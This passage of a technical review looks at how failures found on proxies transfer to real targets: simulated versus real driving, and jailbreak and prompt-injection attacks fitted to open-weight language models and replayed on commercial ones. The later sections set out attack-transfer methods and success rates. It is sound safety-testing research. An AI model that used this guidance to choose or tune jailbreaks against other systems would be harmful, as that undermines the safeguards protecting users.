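The team measured the actuation gap by recording the commands sent to the real car and replaying them to the simulated one. After three seconds at the same throttle settings, the real car had travelled 2.87 metres and the simulated car 0.87 metres more. The simulated car's left turns were 45 per cent too tight, its right turns 14 per cent too tight, and its braking distance 12 per cent too short. The team suspects that the simulated car had been adjusted to match right turns only. The paper also reports a much lower average speed for the simulated car, which is hard to reconcile with the longer distance, so these figures may not be exact.

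Although the simulated car is a poor copy by these measures, it took nearly the same path as the real one once the modular system had the true obstacle positions, and neither car failed. Much of this is due to feedback. Replaying fixed commands lets errors build up because nothing corrects them. In normal driving, the software keeps checking the car's position and adjusting the steering, which cancels many of the errors. When both cars steered themselves along a set of waypoints, their paths differed by 7 to 13 centimetres on most routes. On sharp turns the difference grew to 38 centimetres, because there was less time and room to correct.

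The simulated motion was therefore good enough to show that the planner could get around these obstacles at these speeds, but not to support claims about stopping distance or the car's tightest left turn.

Vehicle-in-the-loop testing uses the real car, so it almost eliminated the actuation gap. It is useful for testing control software, but in this experiment the actuation gap had not affected any result, and the error that did was still present.

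An error reverses a test result only if it is larger than the margin by which the simulated car passed or failed. Let $\rho_P$ be the score in simulation, positive for a pass and negative for a failure, and let $\Delta$ be the change in the score when the same test runs on the real car. Then

$$\rho_T = \rho_P + \Delta,$$

and the result reverses only if $\Delta$ has the opposite sign to $\rho_P$ and $|\Delta| > |\rho_P|$. In the Concord track tests, one pedestrian case passed in simulation by 3.35 metres, but the first real run came 3.91 metres closer and failed. A difference of the same size would have mattered much less if the simulated car had passed by 10 metres.

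The accuracy that a test needs therefore depends on the scenario as well as the simulator. The modular system used the same simulated depth sensor on the easy and hard courses, which differed only in where the obstacles stood. On the easy course, where obstacles came into view early, pure simulation gave the right result. On the hard course, it showed none of the failures.

Small timing errors can determine whether a car hits a pedestrian. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. If the simulation leaves out a delay of that length, a car that stops one metre short of a pedestrian in simulation would hit the pedestrian on the road, though one that stops five metres short would still stop in time. A tester who compared only images or sensor readings would not notice the missing delay.

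### What is known about full-size cars

The tests with the small car show that a perception gap can decide a test's outcome, but not how often this happens on the road. The tracks were indoors, with stationary obstacles and no other vehicles. A model car doesn't reproduce the suspension or weight distribution of a full-size one. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator's graphics were not fully photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the gaps. They expect similar problems, though of a different magnitude, with industrial simulators and full-size cars.

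Paired sensor tests on real vehicles measure the perception gap more directly. *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues, 2023) describes LiDAR recordings of drives on a race track and simulations of the same drives, with the same scene, vehicles and movements. Because the two versions match, differences between the point clouds come from how the simulator models the sensor and the surfaces around it, rather than from different traffic. The study compares the point clouds on individual vehicles and the results of object-detection software, but it does not show whether a car would have driven differently.

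*UniSim* (2023) describes a simulator that generates sensor data with neural networks, and tests how simulation errors affect each stage of a driving system. The researchers ran a system trained on real data on both recorded scenarios and simulated versions of them. They checked whether it detected the same objects, predicted the same movements over the next six seconds and planned the same path five seconds ahead. They report a smaller gap between simulated and real results than with the other simulation methods they compared, although they were assessing their own simulator.

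Comparing the plans is more informative than comparing the images, because it shows whether the driving system responds to differences between the images. But these comparisons use fixed recordings rather than a closed loop, and they don't include a safety requirement. A planned path that is half a metre off may be harmless on an empty road but cause a collision beside a parked lorry, and an average over many scenes counts both errors equally.

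In the few cases that researchers have traced, whether a perception error led to a hazard depended on when it happened and how long it lasted. The Concord collision followed a gap of at least a second in which the software did not detect the pedestrian. The small car detected the obstacles too late on its hard course. But Dreossi and colleagues found that many of their classifier's mistakes never brought the car too close to anything. The number of perception errors is therefore a poor measure of danger, and a simulator that reproduces the average number of errors but not their timing may give the wrong result.

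### Why so few studies follow an error to its effect

Many studies address the reality gap, but most don't examine how it affects test results. A 2026 mapping study by Lambertenghi and colleagues classified 235 papers, selected from more than 4,000 search results, that measure or reduce the gap in testing automated driving. It describes the papers' methods but doesn't combine their findings.

The mapping sorts measurements into four kinds: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes such as collisions. Sensor data are the most common, reported in 107 papers, while only 34 papers report a safety outcome. Sixty-one papers report at least two of the four kinds, nine at least three, and three all four. A paper that measures only one kind cannot show how a difference in sensor data affects the car and then the test result. Papers that measure several kinds do not necessarily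 show this either, and Lambertenghi and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data how many trace an error through to the test result.

The classification is also rough. The small-car experiment is not among the 34 papers with a safety outcome, although it counted collisions and traced them to perception. The true number is probably a little higher, but far more papers are still about how realistic the sensor data are than about whether the realism matters.

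Part of the reason is that 89 of the 235 papers did not test a driving system. They evaluated a simulator, a test rig or a traffic model on its own, so there was no test result that an error could change. Cost must also play a part. Seventy-six papers used a full-size vehicle, most often to study how it moves or behaves, but 30 of the 56 papers on camera perception reported no hardware. On the small car, camera images caused the false alarm and probably the missed failures in the second room, so researchers often study an important source of wrong results without a car.

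A second reason is that three quarters of the papers propose a way to reduce the gap, and they typically test whether the new method comes closer to reality than the old one. This is a sensible way to develop a simulator, but a smaller gap can still be too large. A better LiDAR model also doesn't fix other parts of the simulator, such as pedestrians who never react to the car.

Engineers who test cars already seem to judge simulators by purpose. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries, for about an hour each. The interviewees said fidelity depended on what they wanted to test. A simulator might be adequate for planning or control but unsuitable for perception, sensor effects or hardware timing. They generally moved tests into simulation where they could, and kept physical tests for cases where delays,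 hardware faults or sensor behaviour mattered.

Perception was the hardest part to simulate. The interviewees mentioned lighting, shadows, reflections and surface materials, which are expensive or difficult to reproduce. They were interested in newer methods that reconstruct scenes from real recordings, but said these still handle materials, reflections and deforming objects poorly. One said it is difficult even to judge whether a generated image or point cloud is realistic.

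One interviewee described a gap that comes from the driving software rather than from sensing or motion. Engineers develop a neural network in one software framework, then convert and compress it to run on the car's computer, and the converted version may behave differently or respond more slowly. Even a simulator with perfect sensors and physics would miss these differences if it ran the original network. The small-car experiment could not have found this gap, because every mode ran the driving software on the same desktop computer. A proxy for a production car also has to reproduce the exact software version and the computer it runs on.

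These interviews record what practitioners believe and do not measure how often their simulators are wrong. Song and colleagues did not inspect any test results, and they recruited seven of the nine interviewees through existing contacts. None of the nine described an established way to decide when a simulator is good enough for a particular test.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, already limits what its virtual tests are meant to show. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, its protocol requires physical checks of the simulation and lets testers assume ideal perception within the specified procedure. The small car was tested in a similar way when it was given true obstacle positions, and it passed all eight runs in both simulation and reality. A pass under those conditions can support a claim about planning and control, but the same car failed half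 its real runs on the same course when it had to find the obstacles itself.

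## Why a harder search can find failures that only the proxy has

Lambertenghi and colleagues laid out the small car's obstacle courses by hand. In falsification, a program chooses the tests, scores each by how badly it goes on the proxy, and keeps the worst. A test can go badly because of a weakness that the proxy shares with the target, or because of a defect that only the proxy has, such as a fault in the simulated camera. Both raise the score, so the search collects both kinds of failure. A harder search finds failures with more extreme scores, but how useful they are depends on how much of the extra severity comes from the proxy's own defects.

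### What an extreme score predicts

Suppose that every possible test has a severity on the proxy and a severity on the target, with higher numbers for worse results. Rescale both so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and assume that together they follow a normal distribution with correlation $r$. For a test with severity $p$ on the proxy, the expected severity on the target is

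$$E[T \mid P = p] = r\,p,$$

and the actual results scatter around that value with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. If $r$ is 0.6, a proxy severity of 2 predicts 1.2 on the target, and a proxy severity of 4 predicts 2.4. The same effect makes the top scorers in one exam do a little less well, on average, in the next.

Suppose also that the target fails whenever its severity exceeds 2, which happens in about 2 per cent of all tests.

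| Proxy severity | Expected target severity | Shortfall | Chance that the target fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 16% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 40% |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 69% |

The shortfall doubles from the top row to the bottom row, so a tester who used the proxy's severity as an estimate of the target's would be increasingly wrong. But the target also gets worse, and its chance of failing rises more than fourfold. Under these assumptions, a harder search is worth the effort, and the tester should re-run the most severe proxy failures first.

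That encouraging result can fail if the proxy makes rare, large errors. For example, a simulator bug in the same model might strike one test in 1,000 at random, adding 6 to its proxy severity without affecting the target. This makes little difference to a mild search that keeps every test with a proxy severity above 2. The average target severity of those tests is 1.36, compared with 1.42 without the bug. But when a hard search keeps only tests above 4, 97 per cent of them are there because of the bug. Their average target severity is 0.1, barely more than that of a test picked at random, compared with 2.5 without the bug.

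The bug is a crude stand-in for what statisticians call a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When two independent quantities add up to an unusually large total and one has a much heavier tail, that one usually accounts for nearly all of it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version for the scores used to train language models, where a measured reward is the true value of an answer plus an error. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of answers whose reward exceeds a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising. These results give the two cases above when the true value is severity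 on the target.

Driving tests may often fall somewhere in between, because a car can't do much worse than leave the road at the first bend, which caps the severity of a failure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a case with a capped true value and an exponentially distributed error. Beyond a certain point, raising the measured score doesn't change the expected true value. With a heavier, power-law error, the two can even become negatively correlated among the top scores. For errors with thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb under which a correlation of 0.99 across all cases is still too low to justify selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent. In Concord, only about 2 per cent of the simulated cases were failures. The rule is an approximation and nobody derived it for driving simulators, but it shows that a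 high overall correlation between proxy and target is weak evidence of how well they agree on the extreme cases that a search returns.

These results mostly assume that the proxy's error is unrelated to how the target behaves, and Kwa and colleagues concede that this assumption seems to be violated in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption and constructs an example in which large errors occur mainly where the true value is low. In that example, maximising the measured score drives the true value to its minimum. For a tester, the equivalent would be a simulator whose largest errors occur in situations the real car handles easily, so that the worst simulated failures would be among the safest tests on the road.

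A tester can tell which case applies by re-running failures of different severities on the target, not just the worst ones. If the target's results stop getting worse as severity on the proxy rises, further searching is probably finding defects in the proxy.

### Patterns computed from the network

An optimiser that can use a neural network's weights can find that network's peculiarities even more directly. In their model-car study, Stocco and colleagues took blur, fog and noise from a standard list that takes no account of the network, but they calculated the adversarial patterns from the network itself. They searched for one faint image that would push the steering left or right when added to every camera frame. They used each pattern at two strengths, sometimes for the whole lap and sometimes only near a bend.

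Adversarial patterns produced more false alarms than ordinary degradation, 31 per cent of the simulated failures against about 9 per cent. Stocco and colleagues also graded each lap from 0, for no failure, to 15, for leaving the track for good in the first of five sectors. The physical car did worse than the simulated one in 76 of the 285 pairs with ordinary degradation and better in 44. It did better in 16 of the 36 pairs with adversarial patterns and worse in none. The simulated images were therefore more vulnerable to adversarial patterns, but not to ordinary degradation.

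The team suggests that real camera images vary too much for such a delicate pattern to work reliably, while simulated pixels are clean and predictable. They did not test this explanation, but the results for the three networks fit the idea that some simulated failures were more fragile than others.

| Steering network | Average simulated severity | Simulated failures | Recurred on the physical car |
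|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 15.0 | 12 of 12 | 12 |
| Epoch | 13.8 | 12 of 12 | 10 |
| Chauffeur | 5.1 | 8 of 12 | 0 |

The worse a network did in simulation, the more of its failures recurred, as the normal model predicts. Eight of the ten false alarms came from Chauffeur, whose simulated failures were the mildest. With only three networks, this could easily be a coincidence.

Another reason not to treat the 31 per cent as a measure of how well a fitted attack carries over is that the method computes the pattern from the training images of the network under test. This implies that the physical car's networks, which were trained separately, received patterns fitted to them. If so, the comparison shows that the physical car was harder to attack even with a pattern fitted to its own network. A pattern fitted to the simulated network and copied unchanged to the physical one would probably have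 failed more often.

### Prompts fitted to one language model

With language models, researchers often do copy the input unchanged. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a program to tune two sets of jailbreak prompts on one open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and then sent them to other models. For the first set, the program searched for prompts with the highest and most stable chance of success. For the second, it accepted a somewhat lower chance of success to find prompts where small changes to the wording have a large effect on the model.

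The set fitted for success did better than the sensitive set on Qwen2.5-14B, by 2 to 7 percentage points depending on the prompt collection and the judge. It did worse on all nine other models with results in the main comparison, by 9 to 21 points. The reported transfer rates to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 16 per cent for the success set and 26 per cent for the sensitive set. Wu and colleagues say they don't know why, and their experiment does not separate the effects of the models from those of any filters around the commercial ones.

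However, fitting the prompts to Qwen also appears to have raised their success rate on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The starting prompts succeeded 21 per cent of the time on Llama, compared with 34 per cent for the success set and 48 per cent for the sensitive set after fitting. If the study calculated these rates in the same way, only part of what the search found on Qwen carried over to Llama.

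Angell and colleagues, by contrast, found that prompts which succeed more consistently on the source model transfer better. The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Within one pool of prompts produced the same way, consistent success suggests a weakness that other models may share, so expected severity on the target rises with severity on the proxy. Pools from different searches can have different correlations with the target, so a prompt from one pool can be more severe on the proxy than a prompt from another and still have a lower expected severity on the target. For example, a prompt of severity 3 from a pool with a correlation of 0.6 has an expected target severity of 1.8, while a prompt of severity 4 from a pool that a search has fitted closely to the proxy, with a correlation of 0.3, has an expected target severity of only 1.2.

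This explanation is possible but not established, because Wu and colleagues did not measure how consistently each prompt succeeded over repeated tries. If it is right, success rates on a surrogate model are a reasonable way to rank prompts from one method but a poor way to choose between methods.

### Asking a second proxy

Re-running a failure on a different proxy is the most direct check short of using the target. Suppose two proxies each have a correlation of 0.6 with the target and their errors are independent. If both give a severity of 2, the expected target severity is about 1.8, compared with 1.2 for one proxy. If the proxies share most of their errors, so that their correlation with each other is 0.9, the expected severity rises only to about 1.3. Agreement between two simulators built on the same game engine, or between two language models trained on each other's outputs, may therefore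 add little evidence.

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) combined results from BeamNG and Udacity, two driving simulators that calculate a car's motion in different ways. They generated roads in each simulator, ran every road in both, and grouped the roads by number of bends and sharpest curve. They then multiplied the two failure rates for each group, so that a group counted as dangerous only if the car failed in both simulators. On roads with three bends and one particular curvature, the car failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG, so the combined rate was zero, which matched the target, where the car also passed.

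The target here was a third simulator, a digital replica of the model car that Stocco and colleagues had used. The team trained two versions of each of three steering networks, one on ordinary simulated images and the other on images processed to look real. In four of the six cases, the combined failure rate correlated more strongly with the target's than either simulator's rate did alone. The gains were modest. For DAVE-2 on ordinary simulated images, the combined correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.65 and 0.58 for the separate simulators. With the processed images, the combined correlations were only 0.42 to 0.46, so agreement between the two simulators still left most of the variation in the target's failure rate unexplained.

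*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* compares simulators during the search, scoring each road on how far the car strays in each of two simulators and how closely they agree. The researchers then re-ran a sample of the failures five times in a third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if it recurred every time. On average, 70 per cent were valid, compared with 65 per cent for separate searches in two simulators that exchanged tests afterwards. The figure was 47 per cent for searches in one simulator, where a failure had to recur in both of the others to count as valid.

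Results varied widely around the average. When the search used BeamNG and the Donkey simulator, 99 per cent of the failures found for DAVE-2 were valid, compared with 25 per cent for another driving system. For that second system, BeamNG and Udacity gave 80 per cent. A tester could not have known beforehand which pair to use. The study had no physical car, so a "valid" failure is one on which three simulators agree.

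Requiring agreement also discards real failures. In the normal model, a second proxy with a correlation of 0.6 fails only about a quarter of the time on a test with a target severity of 2.4. The same check would remove about 98 per cent of the failures caused by the one-in-1,000 bug, so agreement is much better at removing freak errors than at confirming ordinary failures. A tester with enough time should move failures on which the proxies disagree down the queue for the target instead of discarding them.

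### Small changes and plain causes

An easier check needs only the original proxy. The tester changes the failing test slightly, for instance by making the pedestrian set off a tenth of a second later, and sees whether the system still fails. Real runs never reproduce a simulated test exactly, so a failure that disappears after a tiny change is unlikely to recur on the road. Noise in real camera images may similarly stop adversarial patterns from working.

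For prompts, the evidence points the other way. When Wu and colleagues made small changes to their fitted prompts, the judge's verdict changed more often for the sensitive set, which also transferred better. At the largest change they report, the verdict flipped for 39 per cent of the sensitive set and 13 per cent of the success set on their own collection of prompts. But these figures count prompts that begin to work after a small change as well as those that stop working. To test whether a particular jailbreak is robust, a tester should start from successes and count only the losses. Even then, this evidence alone doesn't justify discarding a fragile prompt.

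The remaining check is to look for a cause that can be stated without mentioning the proxy. "The car leaves its lane on a single sharp bend" is such a cause. Biagiola and colleagues found a group of roads with one bend on which DAVE-2 failed every time in both simulators, and on the target it failed on half of them. "The car turns left when a certain pattern of pixels covers the image" describes the failure but gives no reason to expect it with another network. For a chatbot, a prompt that works because it disguises a request as something innocent has the first kind of cause, and one that works because of an odd string of characters has the second.

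People can easily invent an explanation for a failure after seeing it, so the tester has to check the explanation on new cases. If sharp bends are the problem, the car should also fail on sharp bends that the search never generated. If a prompt works because it disguises the request, a prompt that uses the same disguise in different words should work too. If the system fails only on the original input, the search has probably found a quirk of the proxy.

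## Substitute models: failures found on open weights

A tester who searches an open-weight surrogate for failures assumes that the target model will fail on the same inputs. This inference depends on a shared cause, which might be common training data, the same starting weights, similar internal representations of requests, or the same gap in safety training.

B can also fail for reasons unrelated to A. If B already complies with a plain harmful request, it will probably comply with a disguised version too, so A's failure on the disguised version adds little evidence about B. A tester therefore needs to measure, as a baseline, how often B complies with the same requests without an attack.

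### The 2023 result and its revision

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a major source of the belief that failures carry over easily between language models. The researchers used a program to search for suffixes, strings of text that make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. They fitted suffixes to open models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families using 25 harmful requests, then tested them on five commercial models with 388 requests.

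| Commercial model | Complied with no attack | Best single suffix | At least one suffix worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as successful if any of several attempts worked, and for PaLM 2 the team also accepted a success in any of eight answers. For GPT-4, the paper's text gives 53.6 per cent but its table gives 46.9. Even so, a single suffix raised GPT-3.5's rate from 2 to 47 per cent, far more than the baseline can explain. Claude 2's rate hardly changed, so transfer already depended heavily on the target model.

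Vicuna's developers trained their model on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, so it partly imitated the model it stood in for. This may have made GPT-3.5 an easy target, and testers cannot expect the same advantage from every open model.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on 13 open models. They fitted three new suffixes to each of three combinations of source models that had worked in 2023. They judged the answers with a classifier instead of a list of refusal phrases, and measured how much each suffix increased the rate of harmful answers compared with using no suffix. Some suffixes carried over to models such as MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama 2 7B and the newer version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero.

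The models that resisted had gone through preference training, in which a developer trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Developers had trained most of the more vulnerable models only on examples of good answers. The two kinds of model sometimes responded similarly to ordinary harmful requests. Saferpaca-7B, which was trained on examples, gave harmful answers to 2 per cent of them, and Starling, which had preference training, to 1 per cent. Yet suffixes worked far better on the models trained on examples. Similar refusal rates on plain requests are therefore a poor reason to choose one model as a proxy for another.

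Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They gave both results little weight because OpenAI might have patched the models and outsiders did not know which filters and system prompts it used. Their open-model results are better evidence that transfer is unreliable.

### Strength on one model, success on another

Researchers want to predict which failures will carry over. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers combined 33 published jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 inputs. Each model answered every input ten times, producing about two million answers. A language model then scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to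 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

If $s_1, \dots, s_{10}$ are the ten scores for one input on one model, Angell and colleagues define the input's strength as the average and its success as the maximum:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} s_j, \qquad \delta = \max_j s_j.$$

An input that scores 1 once and 0 nine times has a success of 1 but a strength of 0.1. For nearly one in five inputs, the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1.

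To compare two models, the team gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's internal state four fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the most similar internal states. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of all these neighbour links in the two models, their similarity is

$$m = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}.$$

Two models that agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt have a similarity of 50/150, or 0.33. Angell and colleagues rarely saw a value above 0.5, which requires two models to agree on about 67 of the 100. They used harmless prompts so that the measure would not just reflect which requests each model refuses.

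Finally, they checked how well an input's strength on one model predicted its success on another, counting a success score of at least 0.5 as a jailbreak. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen input that jailbreaks the target model was stronger on the source model than a randomly chosen input that does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Twenty models give 380 ordered pairs of source and target. The team averaged the two directions for each pair of models, so the results contain only 190 distinct values and hide any case where transfer works well in one direction but badly in the other.

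No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer. Pairs with low similarity varied, and some had strong transfer. High similarity therefore looks close to sufficient for strong transfer, but not necessary.

Angell and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent requests. If two models group prompts in the same way, a disguise that makes the first model group a harmful request with harmless ones should do the same in the second. Jailbreaks may also transfer between dissimilar models for other reasons. One model might have so little safety training that almost anything works on it, or a prompt might exploit a weakness common to most chatbots. The similarity measure could also miss a similarity that exists in other layers or appears only with harmful requests. The study doesn't separate these explanations. In a small causal test, making models more alike also increased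 transfer, which suggests that similarity itself contributes to it.

The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which may matter for testing large commercial systems. However, this finding is based on 15 pairs, because only six of the 20 models are that large. Three of those six are successive 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

A high AUROC also doesn't mean that most failures will carry over. Suppose that only 1 per cent of inputs work on a well-defended target and the AUROC is 0.9. If the strength scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the tester's cut-off catches 70 per cent of the inputs that work, only about one in 15 of the selected inputs will succeed on the target. The ranking would still be valuable, because a selected input is about seven times as likely to succeed as one chosen at random.

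All 20 models were open, and calculating the similarity measure requires access to a model's internal states. An outsider cannot do this for a closed chatbot, so the measure is most useful to a developer choosing a proxy for its own model.

### An unrelated open model

A small open model from one company can be a very poor proxy for another company's product. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an e-mail, in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They fitted injected text to Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and kept only the cases that had worked on it at least once. Then they replayed the text unchanged on seven other models, using 20 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Software checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's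 action, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion.

| Model | Text fitted to one task | Text fitted to many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The commercial models resisted nearly all of the copied text. The ranking was similar for Wu and colleagues' jailbreak prompts, which were also fitted to a Qwen model. OpenAI and Anthropic models were the hardest to affect, and Gemini models were in between.

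GPT-5 still had failures that the copied text did not reveal. When Hofer and colleagues ran a search that could query GPT-5 directly, the injections it produced worked in just under 5 per cent of runs. Across four separate searches, at least one injection worked on 30 per cent of the 80 task combinations. The direct search used a different method, which also did better on Qwen3-4B, so the choice of proxy doesn't explain the whole difference. But a tester who had only replayed text from Qwen3-4B would have missed most of the failures that the direct search found.

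Without a baseline, requests that a model would have answered anyway can be mistaken for successful transfer. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates for three kinds of attack image fitted to an open model with 7 billion parameters. On GPT-5, the images succeeded 24 to 26 per cent of the time, but the same requests succeeded 24 per cent of the time with no attack, so the images added little or nothing. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the images lowered the rate from 30 per cent to between 16 and 20. The researchers attribute the poor transfer to the difference in size between the models, but they lacked the computing resources to fit images to a much larger one.

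Other attacks may transfer better. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that conversational attacks developed on a single open model transferred to closed commercial models at high rates, although transfer among the open models was partial and depended on which model was the source and which was the target. The high rates are consistent with the idea that a disguise in ordinary language transfers better than an odd string of characters, but this study and Hofer and colleagues' differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that.

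### A smaller or open sibling

A model from the same family is a more promising substitute. In Hofer and colleagues' results, the larger Qwen3 models followed the injected instructions in 22 to 36 per cent of runs, at least ten times the rate for GPT-5 or Claude. Text fitted to many tasks kept about three quarters of its success when it moved from the 4-billion-parameter model to the 32-billion one, compared with two fifths for text fitted to a single task.

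Some of this success may not come from the fitted text. On Qwen3-4B, a plain injected instruction without fitted text worked about 25 per cent of the time on messaging tasks and 20 per cent on banking tasks. The larger models may also follow such instructions, and that baseline isn't subtracted from the transfer figures.

Meade and colleagues found that suffixes fitted to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did not reliably work on the 13-billion version, or the reverse. Suffixes fitted to the larger model had little effect to carry over, since they raised that model's own rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Testers should therefore report how often failures recur on the source model before attributing poor transfer to differences between the models. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*,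 examined transfer from the smaller to the larger Llama 2 model and argues that fitted prompts often depend on patterns specific to their source model.

Failures can also carry over from large models to small ones. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts on three large open models and sent them to six small ones with at most about a billion parameters. The prompts' success rate varied, but the share of unsafe answers from a small model still helped distinguish jailbreak prompts from harmless ones. The team therefore used small models to screen prompts before a large model answered them.

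This screening reduced the share of jailbreaks missed by an average of 32 per cent compared with a filter that reads only the prompt, although the standard deviation was 33 per cent. It classified harmless prompts correctly 98 per cent of the time, the same as the existing filter. These results do not establish that the small and large models share a weakness. A very small model may have hardly any safety training to overcome, so an unsafe answer may show only that the prompt asks for something harmful.

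An open model and a closed product from the same developer may be related without sharing weights or safety training. Google, for instance, describes its open Gemma models as based on research and technology from its closed Gemini models. Hofer and colleagues' results for Gemini don't show whether Gemma is a better proxy than an unrelated model, because the text they replayed came from Qwen. To find out, a tester would have to re-run failures from both Gemma and an unrelated model on Gemini.

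### The base model of a fine-tuned product

Many companies fine-tune a published model, meaning they train it further on their own examples. The published base model can then stand in for a product whose weights are private.

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted jailbreak prompts to several safety-trained base models, then tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. Prompts fitted to a version's own base model carried over significantly better than prompts fitted to an unrelated one. This agrees with the similarity results, because fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's internal representation intact. The team could also predict from the base model's internal states which prompts would carry over, which might help testers decide which failures to re-run first.

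Their transfer figure is easy to misread because it is the share of all prompts, including those that didn't work on the base model, that work on both models. If 50 of 100 prompts work on the base model and 40 of those also work on the product, the figure is 40 per cent, even though 80 per cent of the base model's failures recur.

A weakness can survive fine-tuning even when replaying the original attack no longer reveals it. For models that accept images, *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that ordinary attack images fitted to a base model rarely worked on its fine-tuned versions. Images designed to transfer to fine-tuned models succeeded more than 86.5 per cent of the time, even on versions with additional safety training.

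Training can also remove a particular kind of failure, at least when it is designed to. In *Snare* (2026), suffixes fitted to three families of base models stopped working entirely on versions adapted with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Those versions appear to include the paper's defence against such suffixes, so a company that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about insurance can learn little from this result about whether the suffixes would still work on its model.

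Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose may even add failures. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, fine-tuned models on domain-specific data and found that features of the data could make the models unexpectedly easier to attack. A failure on the base model is thus better evidence about the product than a pass, because fine-tuning may have introduced weaknesses that tests on the base model could not find.

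### An earlier checkpoint

A tester who examines a model before release may have an earlier checkpoint than the one customers will use. That checkpoint is probably closer to the target than the other substitutes are. A later checkpoint is often the earlier one with more training, so the fine-tuning results are a reasonable guide. Most weaknesses should survive a short period of further training, and a few new ones may appear.

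Developers can train a later checkpoint against failures that testers reported on an earlier one. Those failures are then the least likely to recur, while unreported weaknesses may remain. Suppose testers report 20 jailbreaks, the developer trains on all 20, and none works on the released model. The transfer rate of zero would show that the repair worked on those inputs, but it would be weak evidence about whether the earlier checkpoint's other failures remain. Testers could get a fairer estimate by withholding some failures from the developer and re-running those on the released model.

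The 20 models in Angell and colleagues' study include successive releases of the same size, such as Gemma and Gemma 1.1, but the main results pool these pairs with all other pairs of models. Comparing only the successive releases would show more directly how much a version change matters.

A commercial model can change while its name stays the same. If a later team gets a different result, it can rule out a change of checkpoint only if both teams recorded the exact version. Zou and colleagues recorded theirs, the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

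### Published traffic-sign attacks on commercial cars

Researchers have made the same inference from open models to products when testing how cars read traffic signs. They optimize a sticker to stop an open image-recognition model from detecting a sign, and expect a real car to miss the sign too. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently fool a commercial car's sign reader in real driving.

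Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on commercial cars more generally. They used four recent car models from popular brands in the United States, labelled C1 to C4 to protect the manufacturers. They chose the three published sign-hiding methods that had already carried over to other recognition models in physical tests. None of the original teams had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the methods and checked that they worked at least about as well as reported on the models they were fitted to.

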